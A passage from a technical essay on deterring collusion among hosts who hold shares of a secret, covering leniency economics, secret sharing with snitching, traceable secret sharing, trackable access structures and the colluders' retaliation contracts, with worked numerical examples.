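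A fall in leniency applications is as ambiguous as a rise, because firms may be forming fewer cartels or may be less afraid of being caught. At a Senate hearing in 2013, Senator Blumenthal warned that the success of leniency, together with tight budgets, could encourage the Antitrust Division to pursue only the companies that came forward. If an authority neglects its own investigations, firms eventually notice, and fewer see a reason to confess.

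Claims by victims can make this fall sudden. American victims can normally recover three times their losses, but Harrington explains in *Leniency Programs* that a 2004 law limits a successful leniency applicant's liability to the losses themselves. Suppose a firm's victims lost 100 and its fine would be 300. The firm pays 600 if it is convicted without leniency and 100 if it reports, so reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of conviction is above one in six, or about 17%. (Under the old rule, a firm that reported would have owed 300, and the chance would have had to be above 50%.) If the chance falls from 20% to 15%, a firm that trusts its partners no longer applies for leniency, even though weaker enforcement has made collusion more attractive.

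Some authorities have tried to make applying for leniency easier or more predictable. In October 2023 the Justice Department announced a safe harbour for companies that discover wrongdoing at a business they have acquired, and in January 2024 the French authority published clearer guidance on how it handles applications. Allen & Overy noted that it was still unclear whether the rise in European applications would lead to more successful cases.

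There is much less field evidence on rewards than on leniency. The American programme described earlier made its first payment in January 2026, so it is too soon to look for an effect on the number of cartels.

### From price-fixing to a single leak

Members of a cartel have to cooperate for years, while two hosts can pool their shares and sell a secret in an afternoon. Once paid, the hosts are much like members of a collapsed cartel, with no joint profits left to protect and a penalty to fear. Most European leniency applicants came forward in those circumstances, so a client has some reason to expect confessions after a sale.

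By then, however, the buyer has the secret. A late report about a cartel still lets the authority compensate customers or prevent the firms from starting again, but a client can't make a buyer forget a key, so leniency has to stop the hosts from colluding in the first place. This makes the studies of new cartels more relevant to the client than those of how long cartels last, and the field evidence on new cartels is mixed.

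Outside detection is also much less likely, since a leak may leave no trace. In Harrington and Chang's model, nobody applies for a partial discount when the chance of detection is close to zero, so the discount has no effect. A client who wants confessions should therefore forgive the first reporter completely. Even then, leniency relies on each host's fear that the other will report. A reward adds a reason to report that doesn't depend on that fear, and the laboratory results suggest that this difference matters. But participants in an experiment risk only small sums, while a company that reports a leak may lose customers when they learn that it took part.

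Crowding out is less of a risk for a smart contract that checks reports automatically, since it has no staff to divert. It could still occur if the client has to examine each report by hand, or decides that the reward makes its own audits unnecessary. Harrington and Chang argue that an authority should increase its enforcement budget when it introduces leniency, and a client has the same reason to keep monitoring its hosts.

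The experiments' findings on stable cartels matter little for a one-off sale, because the hosts have no continuing agreement to maintain. The findings become relevant if the hosts receive new data every month and can sell it each time. The hosts then have future profits to lose, so a rule that makes it hard to resume collusion after a report could make them more reluctant to betray each other.

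## Getting proof that a secret was leaked

A smart contract that rewards reports of a leak has to reject false ones, or a host could earn the reward by accusing an honest partner. A competition authority can check a confession against documents and witnesses before rewarding it, but a smart contract cannot question anyone. The third party in the Traitor's contract has nothing to recompute after a leak, so the reporter has to supply evidence that a program can check.

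The simplest evidence is the secret itself. The client could publish a hash of it when handing out the shares, and the contract could pay any host that produces a matching secret before the client allows anyone to rebuild it. But the client also knows the secret, and could pose as a reporter to seize the deposits of honest hosts. A matching secret also doesn't show which hosts rebuilt it, so it doesn't establish whom the contract should fine. If any three of seven hosts can rebuild the secret, there are 35 possible groups. The colluders may also arrange things so that none of them ever sees the secret.

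### Leaks that leave nothing to show

Suppose the secret is 7 (a real one would be a far longer number) and the client hides it in the line y = 7 + 2x. Host A holds the point (1, 9) and host B holds (2, 11). The client has signed both points, hoping that a leaked point will incriminate whoever leaked it. To collude, A sends B the numbers 1 and 9 without the signature. B can then recover the 7 and use the client's published hash to confirm that it is correct. But B still can't prove to a judge that A leaked the point, because anyone who knows the secret and B's point can work out A's, and the client already knows both points.

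The hosts can hide more with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing one another their inputs. A and B each enter a point, and the joint computation produces the secret, or a single fact about it, in a form that only the buyer can read. Each host sees only scrambled messages, so neither could betray the other.

Kelkar and colleagues set two requirements for a usable proof. If more hosts collude than the scheme allows, at least one of them must be able to convince the judge. Otherwise, it must be impossible to convince the judge, even if the permitted number of hosts work together to frame someone. Checking the proof should also require no private information, so that a smart contract can do it, whereas an investigator who holds a secret tracing key might take a bribe from the colluders.

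### Work that only one machine can do

In 2023 Dziembowski, Faust and Lizurej proposed individual cryptography, which uses tasks that one machine can do quickly but several machines cannot do jointly within a given time. One of their constructions is a form of secret sharing in which colluders cannot rebuild the secret unless one of them learns all of it. This rules out the scrambled joint computation, but the colluder that learns the secret still has to prove how it learned it.

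The proof comes from secret sharing with snitching, which the same three researchers introduced with Mielniczuk in 2024. According to Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025), every leak produces a "snitching proof" that some party took part in illegally rebuilding the secret, provided no large coalition of parties trust each other. The colluder sends the proof to a judge, a smart contract that holds the deposits. The guarantee covers colluders who try to learn only part of the secret, and those who use a joint computation to do it.

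The following two-host version is simpler than the published protocol but uses the same principle:

1. Host A picks a long random string a, and host B picks a string b. Each shows its string to the client, publishes a hash of it and pays a deposit of 350 to the judge.
2. The client hashes a and b together. It then hashes the result together with a and b, and repeats this 10 billion times.
3. The client uses the final result as a key to encrypt the secret, gives both hosts the encrypted secret, and deletes the key and the strings.
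4. When the client wants the secret back, the judge returns the deposits and stops accepting reports. The client then collects both strings and repeats the hashing to recover the key.
5. If anyone proves before then that it knows both strings, the judge takes both deposits and pays that person 600.

Hashing is fast on a single machine but very slow in a joint computation, which has to scramble every small operation. Suppose a single machine can do 10 million hashes a second and a joint computation can do 1,000. The client, working on one machine, needs about 17 minutes to find the key. Two hosts that keep their strings secret from each other have to use a joint computation, which takes about 116 days. If they want the key sooner, one of them has to give its string to the other.

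If B gives b to A, A can prove to the judge that it knows both strings. A gains 250 after losing its own deposit, and B loses 350. A can report B before starting the hashing and still rebuild the secret afterwards. So neither host wants to hand over its string. Sending both strings to the buyer is no safer, because the buyer could collect the 600. As with the earlier contracts, the deposit must exceed what each host would earn from the sale.

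Each of the 10 billion hashing steps has to use both a and b. If only the first step did, the hosts could do that step jointly and let one machine finish the rest without learning either string. The strings also have to enter the hash function in one indivisible operation. Otherwise A could process its own part of each step and pass the unfinished result to B, and the two could complete the chain without revealing their strings.

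A reporter can give the judge a zero-knowledge proof that it knows the strings. It should not send the strings themselves, because anyone watching the blockchain could copy them and claim the reward first. Kelkar and colleagues point out that the reporter can stay anonymous by attaching the address of a new cryptocurrency wallet for the reward.

**Framing.** A cannot frame an honest B without guessing B's string, because B has shown it only to the client. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values. The client is a greater danger because it saw both strings and could claim the 600 itself. An intruder who steals the strings could do the same, and the judge would punish two careless hosts as if they had colluded. The client could avoid seeing the strings by computing the key jointly with the hosts, but the same slow hashing that is supposed to stop the colluders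 would slow this computation too.

The 2024 protocol requires honest parties to do some hashing inside a joint computation, but a hash function that makes this easier for them also makes it easier for colluders. Bormet and colleagues removed the requirement in their 2025 protocol, which works with any hash function, including those least suited to joint computation.

### Extending the scheme to other thresholds

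The same method works for any number of hosts as long as all of them are needed to rebuild the secret. With five hosts, each step of the hashing uses five strings, and whoever rebuilds the secret has to hold all five strings on one machine. Dziembowski and his co-authors also use this case to build schemes with lower thresholds.

The most direct way to lower the threshold is to encrypt the secret separately for every group that may rebuild it. A 3-out-of-5 scheme has 10 such groups, so the client must do the 17 minutes of hashing 10 times, which takes just under three hours. A 10-out-of-20 scheme has 184,756 groups and would take one machine nearly six years. The client could divide this work among many machines, but a large scheme needs a more compact method.

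Adding hosts doesn't necessarily add potential reporters. The scheme guarantees that at least one colluder can prove the collusion, but Kelkar and colleagues assume that the colluders can choose which one. Nine of ten colluders might send their strings to the tenth, because they trust it most or because they can punish it if it reports, and then only the tenth would have proof.

### What the hashing costs, and how it could fail

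The client must repeat the slow hashing every time it stores or recovers the secret. To recover the secret in one second, it can use only 10 million hashes, which a joint computation would finish in less than three hours at the same speeds. The hashing also protects the secret only for a limited time. A delay of 116 days is long enough for a sealed auction bid but not for a wallet key, which may be just as valuable next year. To make colluders wait ten years, the client would have to spend almost nine hours hashing. Replacing the strings later doesn't help, because the hosts can keep the old ones and the old encrypted secret.

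The main assumption is that joint hashing will remain thousands of times slower than ordinary hashing. Better software could narrow the gap. Trusted hardware could remove it, since a chip with a sealed area can take in both strings, hash them at close to full speed and release only the result, so that neither host sees the other's string. The client could choose a hash function that specialised machines compute much faster than any trusted chip, but it would then need access to such a machine itself.

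A broker that all the colluders trust would have the same effect as a sealed chip. It could collect the strings, rebuild the secret and return one bit of it to each host, leaving the hosts with nothing to show a judge. Bormet and colleagues partly address this problem with their 2025 protocol, strong secret sharing with snitching. The 2024 scheme assumed that mutually distrusting colluders had no trusted third party to help them, but the 2025 protocol stays secure even if the colluders have one, such as a smart contract. Kelkar and colleagues note that this covers only one way of retaliating against a reporter. A smart contract is also a weaker helper than a broker because it computes slowly and in public.

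### Evidence that works as a key

Some schemes let colluders take each other's money directly, so no judge has to assess a proof. In *Collusion-Deterrent Threshold Information Escrow*, Mangipudi, Lu and colleagues (2021) design such a scheme for escrow agents, who jointly keep a message locked until a condition set by its author is met. The condition might be the closing date of an auction or the arrival of another allegation against the same person. Agents who pool their shares could read the message early without the author ever knowing.

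Each agent pays a deposit in cryptocurrency before the service starts. The agents get their deposits back when the condition is met, but until then anyone with a certain secret key can transfer the money. The protocol ensures that if the agents unlock a message early, at least one of them can withdraw the deposits of all the others. The system also bans agents that collude.

Mangipudi and colleagues do this by combining joint computation with watermarks and oblivious transfer. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers several versions of an item and the receiver takes one, without the sender learning which. If each version carries a different watermark, the sender cannot tell in advance which mark the receiver has. This makes framing harder, because someone who doesn't know which mark a host received cannot easily forge evidence against it.

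Mangipudi and colleagues model the agents' decision as a game and show that the agents do not collude in equilibrium. They also built a working prototype. They say the scheme makes collusion harder but does not completely solve the problem.

### Proof from the customer

Colluding hosts may sell the use of the secret rather than the secret itself, for example by signing documents they should have refused to sign. In this case, the customer can report them.

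Kelkar and colleagues consider a group of servers, such as a notary service, that jointly hold a key and must record every request on a blockchain. A dishonest customer might pay extra to have a document signed but not recorded, perhaps because it contradicts one that the notary has already signed. The customer can then prove to the judge that it has a valid signature on an unrecorded document, without revealing the document. Producing a signature takes at least t servers, so the proof shows that at least t of them took part, but with ordinary threshold signatures it doesn't show which ones.

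This works because anyone can check a signature. Results that need a separate proof of correctness are less useful as evidence, because the servers can send the answer without the proof. They can also send a proof that convinces the customer but nobody else.

Privacy can also make a proof impossible. Some services issue anonymous credentials, such as single-use tokens that let a person into a website without identifying her. The customer scrambles her request so that the servers cannot recognise the credential later. The record then contains only scrambled requests, any of which could belong to any credential. If a customer could prove that her credential was missing from the record, someone whose credential was properly recorded could give the same proof, because the two records look alike. Honest servers would then lose their deposits. Kelkar and colleagues prove that no reporting scheme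 can avoid this problem as long as the requests reveal nothing.

One proposed method gives up a little privacy. The customer adds a one-way fingerprint of the credential to the request, and the judge can then check whether the fingerprint is in the record. The credential has to be hard to guess. Anyone could compute the fingerprints of common passwords and look for a match, so the method doesn't suit password protocols. It doesn't suit private set intersection either, for a similar reason.

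### Tracing shares offered for sale

All these proofs come from someone who took part in the collusion. Traceable secret sharing lets the client identify a seller without help from the colluders, as long as the client can obtain what the seller sold.

Goyal and colleagues introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021 to stop an anonymous buyer who offers each server $100 for its share. It adds two procedures to ordinary secret sharing. Trace examines what the buyer collected and identifies a server that sold its share, and Judge checks whether the evidence is good enough to convict that server. The client needs the collected shares as well as the buyer's software for combining them, because the software contains no secrets. It might get them if the buyer secretly works for the client or resells them, or if the police seize them.

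A later paper, *Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024), uses a different model, in which a group of fewer than t servers offers its shares for sale. *Traceable Secret Sharing Based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem* (Hoffmann) explains that the sellers put their shares into a "reconstruction box", a program that outputs the secret when the buyer enters enough additional shares. The client can test the box without looking inside it.

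The line from the earlier example shows how such a test can work. Suppose two points are enough to rebuild the secret, and a host puts its point (3, 13) into a box. If the client enters the genuine point (5, 17), the box draws a line through both points and outputs 7. If the client enters the false point (5, 19), the box outputs 4. Raising the second coordinate by 2 lowers the output by 3, which happens only if the hidden point is at x = 3. If the hidden point were at x = 4, the output would fall by 8. The client can then identify the seller by looking up which host received the point at x = 3.

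If the box contained two genuine points, it could ignore the client's input and output 7 every time, and the test would reveal nothing. Traceable sharing therefore works only when there are too few sellers to rebuild the secret. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, describe the same danger in ordinary threshold decryption systems, where t parties can together sell a decryption key that does not identify them. They call this a risk-free profit.

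Identifying the seller doesn't prove its guilt, because the client drew the line and could have built the box itself, using an honest host's point. Goyal and colleagues prevent this by having the client and the host create each share in a joint computation, so that the client never learns the whole share. A dishonest client then cannot produce valid evidence against an honest host, even if all the other hosts help. This protects hosts better than the two-host hashing scheme above, which requires them to trust the client.

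Their guarantee that the client can trace a seller is weaker. For n servers with threshold t, and a box that can tell two secrets apart with advantage ε, the chance of tracing a seller is at least a constant times

nε/(n − t + 1) ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ε/(n − t + 1))

With ten servers, a threshold of four and a perfect box (ε = 1), this expression equals 0.63. If the box is a tenth as good, it falls to 0.13. An extension covers servers that perform a calculation on the client's data, but it replaces the 1 in the denominator with the number of elementary steps in the calculation. For a million steps, the expression is about 1.4 in a million. The true chance may be higher, but if the client could count only on this one, it would need a fine of about 70 million to deter a sale worth 100.

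Later work has tried to make the method more practical. According to Hoffmann, shares in the 2021 scheme grow with the square of the secret's length, so a 256-bit key needs shares of roughly 65,000 bits. Hoffmann credits Boneh, Partap and Rotem with the first practical versions. Baghery, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) point out that these schemes assume the client hands out valid shares. Hosts could check their shares against public data, but a box could then use the same data to recognise a false point such as (5, 19) and return no answer, making the client's test useless. Luong, Park and colleagues (2025) call this the Provenance Paradox in *TSS-PV*, and their scheme aims to combine public checking with tracing.

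The earlier guarantees have a more serious problem. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) shows that it is easy to build boxes that defeat the tracing in all previous schemes. It gives stronger security definitions and new schemes that satisfy them, one of which needs only one-way functions, a very basic cryptographic tool. A client relying on tracing should ask which definition a scheme meets, because a security proof under the old definitions doesn't rule out such boxes.

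### Working out who else took part

A proof that someone leaked the secret may identify only one colluder or none. The contract could then fine every host, but honest hosts would lose money for a leak they had no part in, and some might refuse to join. In their 2025 paper on verifiable secret sharing, Gong, Kate and colleagues propose trackable access structures, which make the colluders easier to identify so that the other hosts don't lose money.

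An access structure is the list of groups that can rebuild a secret. In a 3-out-of-7 scheme it includes all 35 groups of three. A trackable structure allows fewer groups and chooses them so that they overlap very little. Gong and her co-authors build theirs from Steiner systems, which are collections of groups arranged so that any given set of members, of a fixed size, appears together in exactly one group. The smallest interesting example has seven hosts and these seven groups:

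| Group | Members |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | A, D, E |
| 3 | A, F, G |
| 4 | B, D, F |
| 5 | B, E, G |
| 6 | C, D, G |
| 7 | C, E, F |

Every pair of hosts appears in exactly one group. If A reports that someone has rebuilt the secret and there is proof that B took part, the third member must have been C. In an ordinary 3-out-of-7 scheme, the third member could have been any of the other five hosts.

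Suppose each host has paid a deposit of 350. The contract takes B's and C's deposits, 700 in total, returns A's deposit and pays A a reward of 300. That leaves 400, so D, E, F and G can each receive 100 in compensation and get their deposits back. The three colluders lose 400 between them, apart from anything they earn from the secret, so they cannot make money by staging a report.

Having fewer groups also makes the client more likely to lose access to its secret. A 3-out-of-7 scheme still works no matter which four hosts fail. In this structure, every group shares a member with every other, so if A, B and C all fail, every group loses a member and the remaining hosts cannot rebuild the secret. Gong and her co-authors measure this robustness by the smallest number of hosts whose failure would disable every group. They also construct structures that are less tightly packed but more robust.

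In the seven-host example, the method identifies C only if A and B rebuilt the secret with a single partner. If A and B only offered their two shares for sale, C may be innocent. The colluders could also invite a fourth host they don't need. If A, B and C rebuild the secret with D, and the contract has evidence against A and D, the method would identify the third member as E, who wasn't involved. The contract therefore needs proof that the secret was rebuilt, and there must be some reason to believe that no extra hosts joined in.

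*Traceable Secret Sharing Schemes for General Access Structures* (Farràs and Guiot, 2025) extends the tracing of reconstruction boxes to structures other than simple thresholds. In principle, a client could therefore trace shares in a scheme like this one too, although the shares in a box made by a whole group would still be untraceable.

### Choosing a method

The methods cover different kinds of collusion, so a client may need more than one. Tracing deals with hosts that sell their shares separately, while snitching deals with groups large enough to rebuild the secret. A snitching proof can exist before the colluders have finished rebuilding the secret, but tracing starts only after the client obtains what the hosts sold. That may be too late if the hosts have leaked something like an AI model's weights.

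| Method | What it proves | Who can prove it | When the proof is available | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret sharing with snitching | Someone took part in an illegal rebuilding | At least one colluder, possibly chosen by the others | During the collusion | Colluders that fully trust each other, a trusted broker or chip with a fast machine, or much faster joint computation |
| Collusion-deterrent escrow | The agents unlocked a message early | At least one agent, by taking the others' deposits | When the agents unlock the message | Agents that fully trust each other |
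| Proof of unrecorded service | At least t servers answered a request outside the public record | The customer | When the customer receives the answer | Requests that reveal nothing, and answers that only the customer can verify |
| Traceable secret sharing | A particular host's share is in the material for sale | The client, or anyone else with the means to trace it | After the client obtains the material | Groups large enough to rebuild the secret themselves |
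| Trackable access structure | Which other hosts belong to a partly identified group | The contract, using evidence from elsewhere | After a report | No evidence against the first members, or colluders that bring in extra hosts |

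## Protecting the reporter against retaliation by the other colluders

A host that can prove a leak may still keep quiet if its partners can punish it for reporting. The Colluder's contract in the two-host example had no fine for reporting, but the hosts could add one. Kelkar and colleagues call this tactic smart collusion. The client has to announce its rules first, so the hosts can design a retaliation contract around them. Colluders pay deposits into this contract, which destroys or redistributes the money if anyone reports.

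### From a simple plot to a retaliation contract

Kelkar and colleagues analyse three games, each of which adds something to the one before. (In their formulas t is the threshold, not the colluders' deposit of 450 in the two-host example.)

In the base game, rebuilding the secret requires all n hosts. Each host gains V if they all collude and nothing if any of them refuses. Without a reporting scheme, the hosts do best by colluding.

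In the whistleblowing game, the client first takes a deposit D from each host. If the hosts collude, one or more of them will hold a proof, and each holder decides whether to report without knowing what the others will do. After a report, the client's contract takes money from every host's deposit and uses some or all of it to pay a reward. Reports are anonymous, so the contract cannot distinguish two reporters from one host that reports twice.

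Suppose five hosts would each gain 100 from colluding. The client takes a deposit of 101 from each and pays 104 for a single report, but nothing if it receives two or more. Any report costs all five hosts their deposits. If everyone else is silent, a host with proof earns an extra 3 by reporting, so silence is unstable. If one host reports, the other four each lose 1 overall. If several report, all five do. Either way, at least one host would have done better by refusing to collude, and one refusal is enough to stop the plot.

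In the retaliation game, the colluders also sign their own contract before they begin. If someone reports, the contract here only has to burn 4 from each colluder, meaning it sends the money to an address nobody can spend from. A reporter then ends up with 99 instead of 100, so all five can collude and stay silent.

### Why a large enough threat always works

The client can offer a bigger reward, but if the money comes from the deposits, a reporter can collect at most all n deposits of size D. One of them was its own, so it gains at most (n − 1)D. A colluder that would lose that much under the retaliation contract has no reason to report. With five deposits of 101, a retaliation deposit of 404 from each colluder is enough, whatever formula the client uses for rewards. If the client added 1,000 of its own money, the figure would rise to 1,404, which the colluders could match. Kelkar and colleagues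 therefore conclude that no reporting scheme can be secure against colluders who can lock up unlimited sums.

Reporting anonymously doesn't prevent retaliation. The client's contract runs in public, so the colluders can see that someone has reported even if they don't know who, and their own contract can punish all of them, including the reporter. Kelkar and colleagues prove that a retaliation contract that uses the reporter's identity can do nothing that one without it couldn't do with the same deposits.

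Better evidence doesn't weaken the threat of retaliation either. If rebuilding the secret takes all n hosts, a single proof already implicates all of them, yet the threat still works. It also works when the threshold is lower and the proof names each colluder. The names let the client spare innocent hosts, but they don't make a colluder more willing to report.

A smart contract acts only when someone sends it a message, so someone must tell the colluders' contract about a report. The colluders can offer a small payment to any outsider who does. Without outsiders, they could pay the reporter's fine to colluders who hold no proof, which gives those colluders a reason to trigger it. If all of them hold proof, the contract can reward a colluder who alone triggers the penalties and burn everyone's money if more than one does. Each colluder then has a reason to trigger the penalties, so the threat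 is believable. The client used the same trick to encourage reports.

### The one-report mechanism

Since the client can't rule out retaliation, it can only try to make retaliation expensive. In the one-report mechanism, each host's deposit is V plus an extra amount γ. A single reporter receives everyone's deposits. If two or more reports arrive, all the hosts lose their deposits and nobody gets a reward. (The exact formulas add a tiny sum to break ties.)

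With five hosts, V = 100 and γ = 50, each deposit is 150 and the reward is 750. The colluders have two ways to respond:

- They can enforce silence. A reporter gains 600 after losing its own deposit, so the retaliation contract must threaten to take at least 600 from it.
- They can choose one host to report and share the reward. The other four have each gained 100 and lost 150, so each needs 50 to break even. The reporter pays a deposit of 200 into the retaliation contract as a guarantee that it will hand this money over.

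If the retaliation deposit is less than 200, the reporter can keep the reward and forfeit the deposit, which leaves at least one of the other hosts with a loss. That host will foresee the loss and refuse to join. In general, the mechanism withstands retaliation deposits of up to (n − 1)γ, or (t − 1)γ when any t hosts can rebuild the secret.

When only one colluder holds the proof, no other reward formula does better than the mechanism's. Suppose the retaliation contract takes (t − 1)γ from the holder after any report and gives γ to each of the other colluders. If the client's reward minus the holder's own deposit is below (t − 1)γ, the holder stays silent and everyone keeps V. If it is higher, the holder reports and the others break even. The colluders can ensure that only one of them holds the proof by choosing who receives it. For several proof-holders, the paper shows that the mechanism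 is the best of a broad class, but leaves open whether some unusual scheme could beat it.

The table gives the largest retaliation deposit that the mechanism withstands when V = 100. The last column gives the deposit that is always enough to enforce silence, provided the reward is at most t deposits.

| Threshold t | Withstood with D = 150 | Withstood with D = 1,000 | Always enough to silence, D = 1,000 |
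|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 1,800 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 200 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| 10 | 450 | 8,100 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| 1,000 | 49,950 | 899,100 | 999,000 |

Kelkar and colleagues summarise their result as protection against retaliation deposits of up to roughly (t − 1)D, where t is the threshold and D is the client's deposit. This approximation is accurate when D is much larger than V. With a deposit of 150 and a threshold of ten, the mechanism withstands retaliation deposits of only three times the client's deposit, rather than the nine times the approximation gives.

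These figures also apply to each potential reporter separately. If only one colluder holds the proof, only that colluder has to pay into the retaliation contract. If ten hosts each deposit 150, the client already holds 1,500, but one host can defeat the scheme with just over 450 more. The mechanism is therefore most useful when no single host has much spare cash.

When the threshold t is lower than the number of hosts, the contract may be unable to identify the colluders, so it takes every host's deposit. In a 3-out-of-5 scheme, two innocent hosts would each lose their deposit of 150. The client should limit the reward to t deposits. If the reporter received all five, the three colluders would lose 450 and receive 750, profiting at the innocent hosts' expense.

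### Putting a value on the secret

The client has to know V, the colluders' gain, to set the deposit. If it assumes V is 100 and sets the deposit at 150, but V is actually 160, the deposit is smaller than the gain and the colluders can ignore reports.

A cryptocurrency wallet is an easy case because thieves can take no more than its balance. If ten hosts hold the key to a wallet worth 1,000,000 and any four can rebuild the key, each of four thieves gains V = 250,000. With γ at 100,000, each host deposits 350,000. After a report, the contract can pay the reporter 1,400,000 and refund the owner's 1,000,000, leaving 1,100,000. If all ten hosts were needed to rebuild the key, V would be only 100,000, but the ten deposits of 200,000 would cover only the reward. Each host would have to deposit another 100,000 to refund the owner as well.

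For secrets that are harder to value, Kelkar and colleagues suggest treating the deposits as insurance. The client names the loss it wants to insure and pays a premium, and the hosts increase their deposits to match. A client that conspires with its hosts can't benefit from exaggerating the loss, because the payout comes from the hosts' own deposits. The premium discourages clients from making hosts lock up money unnecessarily. But a client may not know how much to insure if, for example, a notary service that signs two contradictory documents could cause almost any amount of damage.

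### When the colluders report themselves

Sharing a reward is even easier if the colluders can report from an account that they control jointly. No single host could then keep the reward for itself, so the colluders wouldn't need a retaliation deposit. In the first five-host example, a program could send the report automatically and divide the reward of 104 equally. Each host would gain 100, lose its deposit of 101 and receive 20.8, for a profit of 19.8.

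The client can prevent staged reports by burning part of the deposits after a report. In the version that Kelkar and colleagues propose, each of the five hosts pays 175 instead of 150, and the reward falls from 750 to 375. The contract burns the remaining 500, which equals what the five gained by colluding, so they have nothing left to share. They can still enforce silence with a retaliation deposit of at least 200, the same minimum as without burning. An extra 25 per host seems a reasonable price for preventing staged reports. The client could also use recent cryptographic methods to check that a single party controls the account.

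### Services that stay open indefinitely

Kelkar and colleagues obtain a stronger result for continuing services, such as the notary service described earlier. Here the potential reporter is the customer who buys an unrecorded signature. The servers leave their deposits in place while they run the service, so the customer can report at any time.

To stop the customer from reporting, the servers would have to hold its retaliation deposit for just as long. Otherwise the customer could wait until it got the deposit back and then report. At an interest rate of 6%, locking up 10,000 costs 600 a year, and locking it up forever is equivalent to giving it away. A customer who wants a single document signed is unlikely to agree to that. Kelkar and colleagues therefore argue that server deposits only slightly above V are enough, however much money the colluders have.

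The result depends on anonymity, because servers that knew which customer had reported them could look for other ways to punish that customer later. It is also limited to customers who come and go, since a regular customer might be willing to leave a deposit in place for years.

The argument also seems to overlook staged reports. The servers could require the customer to report within a week and share the reward, so they would need to hold its deposit only for that week. To prevent this, the client's contract would have to burn enough of the servers' money that a report would leave the whole group with a loss, as in the version with deposits of 175. The group would then have to rely on the customer never reporting, which requires the permanent deposit.

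### The two-host contracts under retaliation

In the two-host example, a follower earns 160 by reporting and 140 by staying silent. Suppose the hosts add a clause to the Colluder's contract that burns 30 from each of them whenever the client calls in the third party. Reporting then earns the follower only 130, so it stays silent. The clause also removes the ringleader's incentive to report its own plot, because reporting would now earn it 50 instead of 80, which is less than the 60 it gets from colluding quietly. The Traitor's contract therefore fails, since the ringleader can again propose collusion safely.

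The clause needs no new money, since each host has already deposited 450 in the Colluder's contract. A larger reward wouldn't solve the problem, because the client must keep it below 370 to prevent staged betrayals. Even at 370, the follower would gain only 290 by reporting, and the colluders could burn more than that from their existing deposits.

The hosts can make their own payments depend on whether the third party was called, and they can also work out why it was called. Dong and colleagues assume that a client won't pay for a recheck without clear evidence of a problem, so if the client orders one even though the two answers match, the ringleader can infer that the follower has reported. The claim by Dong and colleagues that "a counter contract is pointless" therefore fails.

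### Why the client should not respond only to reports

Economists have studied the same problem in organisations. *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2014) considers a principal who relies on a monitor to report a misbehaving agent. For example, a government might rely on a junior colleague to report a misbehaving official. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

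If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, the agent can infer from an intervention that the monitor complained. The agent can then keep the monitor quiet by threatening retaliation, and because the threat works, the agent never has to carry it out. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019), the published version, states that a principal that is too responsive to information shuts down communication. The principal should sometimes intervene without a complaint and sometimes ignore one, so that an intervention is weaker evidence that the monitor complained.

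Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest first getting monitors to complain and then increasing enforcement, without making an intervention stronger evidence that the monitor complained. For instance, a principal might begin by investigating 10% of cases with a complaint and 2% of those without, then later raise these rates to 50% and 10%. An investigation would still be five times as likely after a complaint, so the agent could infer no more from it than at the start. The method doesn't require hard proof, and they show that even unverifiable reports from monitors with mixed motives can be used to bound the amount of corruption.

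### Random disputes with two hosts

A client with two hosts can apply this idea by sending some matching answers to the third party at random. Let q be the share of tasks it rechecks. Two hosts that cheat quietly make 200 between them if there is no recheck. If there is one, they lose deposits of 700 and burn another 60. On average they make

200(1 − q) − 760q = 200 − 960q

which is less than the 40 they could earn honestly when q is above 1/6. If both hosts are honest, the client pays the third party's fee of 250 for each recheck. Rechecking one task in six therefore costs it about 42 per task.

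A much lower recheck rate is enough to make the follower report again. A silent follower now risks losing its deposit in a random recheck, so if the client rechecks a fraction q of tasks, silence is worth 140 − 480q. Reporting is worth 130, so it pays more than silence when q exceeds about 2.1%, or one task in 48. Rechecking at that rate costs the client about 5 per task.

The colluders can respond by raising the fine, but they then lose more in every random recheck. If the client rechecks more than 14.5% of tasks, or about one in seven, no fine can make collusion profitable. At 14.5%, the best fine for the colluders is 100. The follower expects 60 whether it reports or not, and the pair makes 40, the same as for honest work. The client pays about 36 per task for rechecks. If the reward were 300 instead of 100, the client would need to recheck 10.7% of tasks and would pay about 27 per task.

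These savings are small. Without a reward for reporting, the client would have to recheck 17.8% of tasks to deter the pair, which would cost about 44 per task. The reward saves 8 per task, or 18 if the reward is 300, while the second host costs 100. Using two hosts and rechecking one task in seven costs the client 236 per task in total, compared with the 145 calculated earlier for a single host. If hosts can write retaliation contracts, a client that can have its work recomputed is therefore better off with one host.

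Barring the ringleader from leniency makes matters slightly worse. The colluders have to burn their fines only because either of them might report. If only the follower can report, their contract can pay the follower's fine to the ringleader instead. The threat then costs the pair nothing, and the client must again recheck 17.8% of tasks.

Random disputes protect a reporter only if the colluders can't tell them apart from real ones. But the Traitor's contract puts the client's 550 and the reporter's 250 on a public blockchain before the deadline for answers, where a ringleader can look for them. The client could open a decoy contract with itself before each random recheck, though the final payments might still reveal which contracts were real. In a scheme Kelkar and colleagues describe, each host sends an encrypted message containing either a proof or meaningless data, and nobody can open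 the messages until the reporting period ends. This keeps a host's choice secret while the others are still deciding, but not after the contract pays out.

The client also has to convince the hosts that it will keep paying for rechecks that find nothing. A public lottery would convince them but expose the reporter, because any dispute the lottery hadn't chosen must have come from a report. A private lottery hides the reporter but lets the client skip rechecks to save money.

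Random responses are harder to use when hosts hold shares of a secret, because a third party has nothing to recompute. The client could confiscate deposits at random to disguise real reports, but this would punish honest hosts. With a deposit of 150, doing this in 1% of jobs would cost each host 1.5 per job on average, and the client would have to raise their pay to match. The client could also ignore some valid proofs, which would make reporting less attractive.

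### Could real colluders use such a contract?

Two hosts need no extra money, because the deposits in the Colluder's contract already cover the fine, but larger groups do. In the five-host example with deposits of 150, one colluder can defeat the mechanism by locking up just over 200 and sharing the reward, but this makes the leak public. A company with other customers to lose would probably prefer silence, which requires about 600.

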